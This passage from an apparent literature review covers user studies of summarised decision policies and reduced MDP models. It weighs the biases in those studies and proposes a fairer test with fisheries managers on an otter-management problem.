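Checking a policy may be easier than checking these rules, because a policy usually fixes one action per state, while a rule allows many plans and the reader has to consider all of them. But chance can still lead a policy along many different paths, and a reviewer who wants to rule out a bad outcome has to consider those too. Siu and colleagues propose showing example runs beside each rule and training people to look for violations, as auditors do.

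### The missing test of reduced models

None of these tests used a K-MDP. Ferrer-Mestres and colleagues left tests with experts to future work, and the advertisement for the student project at Monash University contains no results. The latest K-MDP publication the advertisement lists is the 2024 preprint, so a test with readers may have appeared since.

The most relevant evidence on grouping states is mixed. Grouping states by action helped people predict actions in the *ATA* study, but grouped rules or graphs did worse than the alternative in tests by Luss and colleagues and by Boggess and colleagues. However, both teams compared their own method with a competing one they had adapted themselves, on tasks they had chosen. All the results in the table call for similar caution, because every test includes a method that at least one of its researchers had helped develop.

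Most participants were members of the public or students, and most problems were small games or simple driving scenes whose rules take a few minutes to learn. A fisheries manager knows far more about the real system and might find a fault that a layperson would miss, or might assume that the model includes familiar biology when it doesn't. Only Huang and colleagues' Pong test and Siu and colleagues' experiment deliberately gave readers faulty material to judge, so the other results provide little evidence about whether a summary would help an auditor find a dangerous mistake.

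The otter problem would allow a fairer comparison. Yang and colleagues' six-group model gives the original action in all 819 states, so the full table, the six-group model and a selection of important states could all present the same policy. Any difference in readers' performance would then come from the presentation. Managers could predict actions in states they hadn't seen, look for a planted fault and say how sure they were of each answer. Experts are scarce, so each would probably have to try more than one format, as in the tests by Boggess and colleagues. Each format would then need a different policy so that managers couldn't answer later questions from memory.
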